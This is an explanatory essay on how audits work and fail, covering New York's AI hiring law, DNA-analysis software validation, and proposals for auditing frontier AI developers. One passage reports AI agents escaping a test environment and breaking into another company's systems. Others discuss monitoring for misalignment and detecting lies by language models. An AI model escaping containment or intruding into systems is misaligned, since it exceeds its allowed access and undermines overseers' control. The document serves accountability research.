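Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144. They can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which relied on complaints to find violations. An applicant therefore had to suspect that an employer had used a covered tool, see that an audit or notice was missing, and complain to the right office.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. They also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found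 one. The department had not properly used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the department had taken action under the law. Enforcement, the last step, was missing along with several earlier ones. A defective bias audit could have stayed on an employer's website unchallenged, because the department had missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

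But the Comptroller's review did produce some accountability in Bovens's sense, with the department answering for its failures before any employer did. The department had to explain its work to an outside body, which judged that work publicly, and it agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper, which advises employers, told them to expect stricter enforcement.

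### Software that interprets DNA evidence

New York's law had no pass mark and little enforcement. Forensic laboratories are a useful comparison because they have a technical standard for testing their software, and judges can refuse to admit the results. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines how laboratories test probabilistic genotyping software, which helps analysts decide whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime scene sample. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits two explanations, such as that the suspect contributed DNA or that a stranger did.

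A laboratory has to test the software before using it on cases. ASB 018, an American standard published in 2020, sets out what these tests should cover. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, but they are not independent in the sense used for Local Law 144, because the laboratory runs them itself and the software's developer seems to have carried out parts of some.

The researchers compared five test reports with the standard, choosing the most lenient reading whenever its wording was unclear. On that reading, all five complied. Yet the reports left important questions untested:

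- **The analyst's estimate.** An analyst normally has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in the sample. In one New York report, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. Laboratories in Florida and Maryland gave the software the correct number in their main accuracy tests, which nobody could do in a real case.
- **Acceptable error.** The Maryland laboratory reported that the software missed true contributors in up to 16 per cent of tests and concluded that it had performed "as expected". It had not stated beforehand what error rate would be too high.
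- **Limits on use.** None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out particular types of sample.

Tests were meant to set such limits, but the standard does not require this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but they can do both without measuring much.

Only the Maryland report claims to follow the standard, and three of the five reports are older than it. The study therefore shows what the standard permits but can't show what effect it had. It also covers only five reports, while the developer says that 91 American laboratories use the software. But older tests could meet the standard, which suggests that it required little that laboratories weren't already doing.

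In two federal cases in the study, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, the judge treated compliance with standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence. A defendant can use a test's clear limits against the laboratory, but a test without them may help the prosecution, because the laboratory can tell the judge that it met the standard.

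### Michael Power and the audit of paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for results like these in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect the systems it uses to control itself. Organisations respond by producing the plans, records and sign-offs that auditors can check. Over time an audit can come to verify the paperwork and leave the quality of the work largely unexamined, while still reassuring the public.

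Power's thesis fits the DNA tests well, and it also fits management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, whose internal audits check whether a company follows its own procedures. It fits Local Law 144 less well, because auditors under that law have to calculate ratios that measure outcomes for applicants, not the quality of the employer's records. New York's problems came more from narrow scope, poor data and weak enforcement than from auditors who looked only at documents.

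The thesis also allows for audits that work. Checking records is worthwhile if the records are hard to fake and bad ones have consequences. The danger is greatest when a company writes the plan, chooses the auditor and only has to prove that it followed the plan. The new Illinois law comes close to this arrangement, although it specifies some of what a developer's plan must cover.

### Proposals for frontier developers

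Specialists in AI evaluation have tried to design audits that avoid these problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and that they examine the whole company instead of a single model. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

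| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
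| 3 | A fuller picture, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a light review as a thorough one. But as of January 2026, even the best audits could not rule out that a developer had misled the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Audit findings would expire once changes to the system made them unreliable. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have both expertise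 in the field and a stake in its growth.

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) investigated whether auditors could sometimes manage with less access. They simulated audits by training small neural networks to do the auditor's job. They varied how much access the simulated auditor had to the model's internal workings, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. They then looked for combinations that gave equally accurate results, because an auditor could choose among these, using more of one resource to make up for less of another.

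| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | More questions and a larger auditing network |
| Detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another | Access to the model's internal calculations |
| Detecting lies by a language model | A first look inside the model, with modest gains from the other two resources |

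In the hiring example, the gap between men and women is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. An auditor can estimate a gap like this from the tool's decisions without seeing how the tool works, but New York's auditors struggled to get data. Where the developer may be tampering with the tool's answers, asking for more of them is a poor substitute for looking inside the model.

The first two experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, and only the third used large language models. The results also depend on the auditing methods tested, and a better method might need fewer resources. The results are a reason to negotiate over data and computing power as well as access, but they don't establish how much of each to demand.

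### Two outside reviews of AI companies

Goyal and colleagues describe how little authority an outside investigator can have, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 did not require a report of the incident because the law defines critical incidents narrowly.

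A review of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, went better. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims nobody intended, was low. In October METR published its *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic’s Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

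METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that readers of the public version could not.

The review shows what outsiders can add, since METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. A pass-or-fail certificate would have lost that distinction. But the review was voluntary. METR could embarrass Anthropic and give customers or regulators criticisms to use, but it could not make the company improve its monitoring or agree to another review the following year.

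### The shortage of auditors

A legal duty would solve that problem only if enough people could do the work. A newspaper column republished under the name of Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist." This is a little unfair, because organisations such as METR already do similar work. But Brundage and colleagues agree that the field must grow quickly, and they warn against letting quality fall as it does. They recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities. California's new register of auditors is a modest step in that direction.

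In New York's immature audit market, Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Checking whether a frontier developer can control its most capable models requires much rarer skills than checking a hiring tool's ratios, which takes some arithmetic and a good dataset. Many of the people who have those rarer skills work for the developers.

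A small market could also threaten auditors' independence. Only a handful of companies are likely to need a frontier audit, so an auditor that lost one as a client might lose much of its income, and would know this when wording a criticism. Training more auditors would not remove that pressure, because they would compete for the same few clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

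### The case for imperfect audits

One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared Local Law 144 to the first pancake in a batch, which usually comes out badly: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." On this view, an early audit law should be judged by more than the number of companies it catches, because it also trains auditors, makes companies collect data, and reveals which rules don't work.

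Auditors told Groves's team that clients had begun to document their systems and that more employees felt entitled to a say in how the company used AI. One said clients moved from denial to despair and then acceptance as they saw their results. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

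Some employers stopped using automated hiring tools after New York City's Local Law 144 required bias audits of them. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others had stopped even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited. Using fewer tools means less algorithmic bias, but recruiters can discriminate too, and the law does not require audits of recruiters' decisions.

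Bad audits can also do harm. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An applicant who believed that claim might be less likely to complain than if there had been no audit.

The strongest evidence for the pancake theory is the research itself, because Gerchick and colleagues could identify missing data, invented scores and low ratios only after the law had forced employers to publish something. Their proposals respond to what went wrong and include a central public register, a standard format and a duty to keep old audits online. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by what they do, so that an employer could not escape the law by describing its decisions differently. They also suggest setting a minimum ratio.

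Lawmakers have taken up some of these problems. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would cover tools even when a human manager has the main role in the decision. Another bill, printed by the New York State Senate, would require an assessment by an "impartial auditor" and define that term. The city has been more cautious. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

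The bills that Fisher Phillips describes would also let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers. Of all the proposed changes, this would do the most to connect audits with redress, because an applicant who found a ratio of 0.6 on an employer's website could take it to court without waiting for a city department to read it. But the right to sue would also give employers another reason not to publish low ratios, so it would work only if the state could find and punish those that failed to publish.
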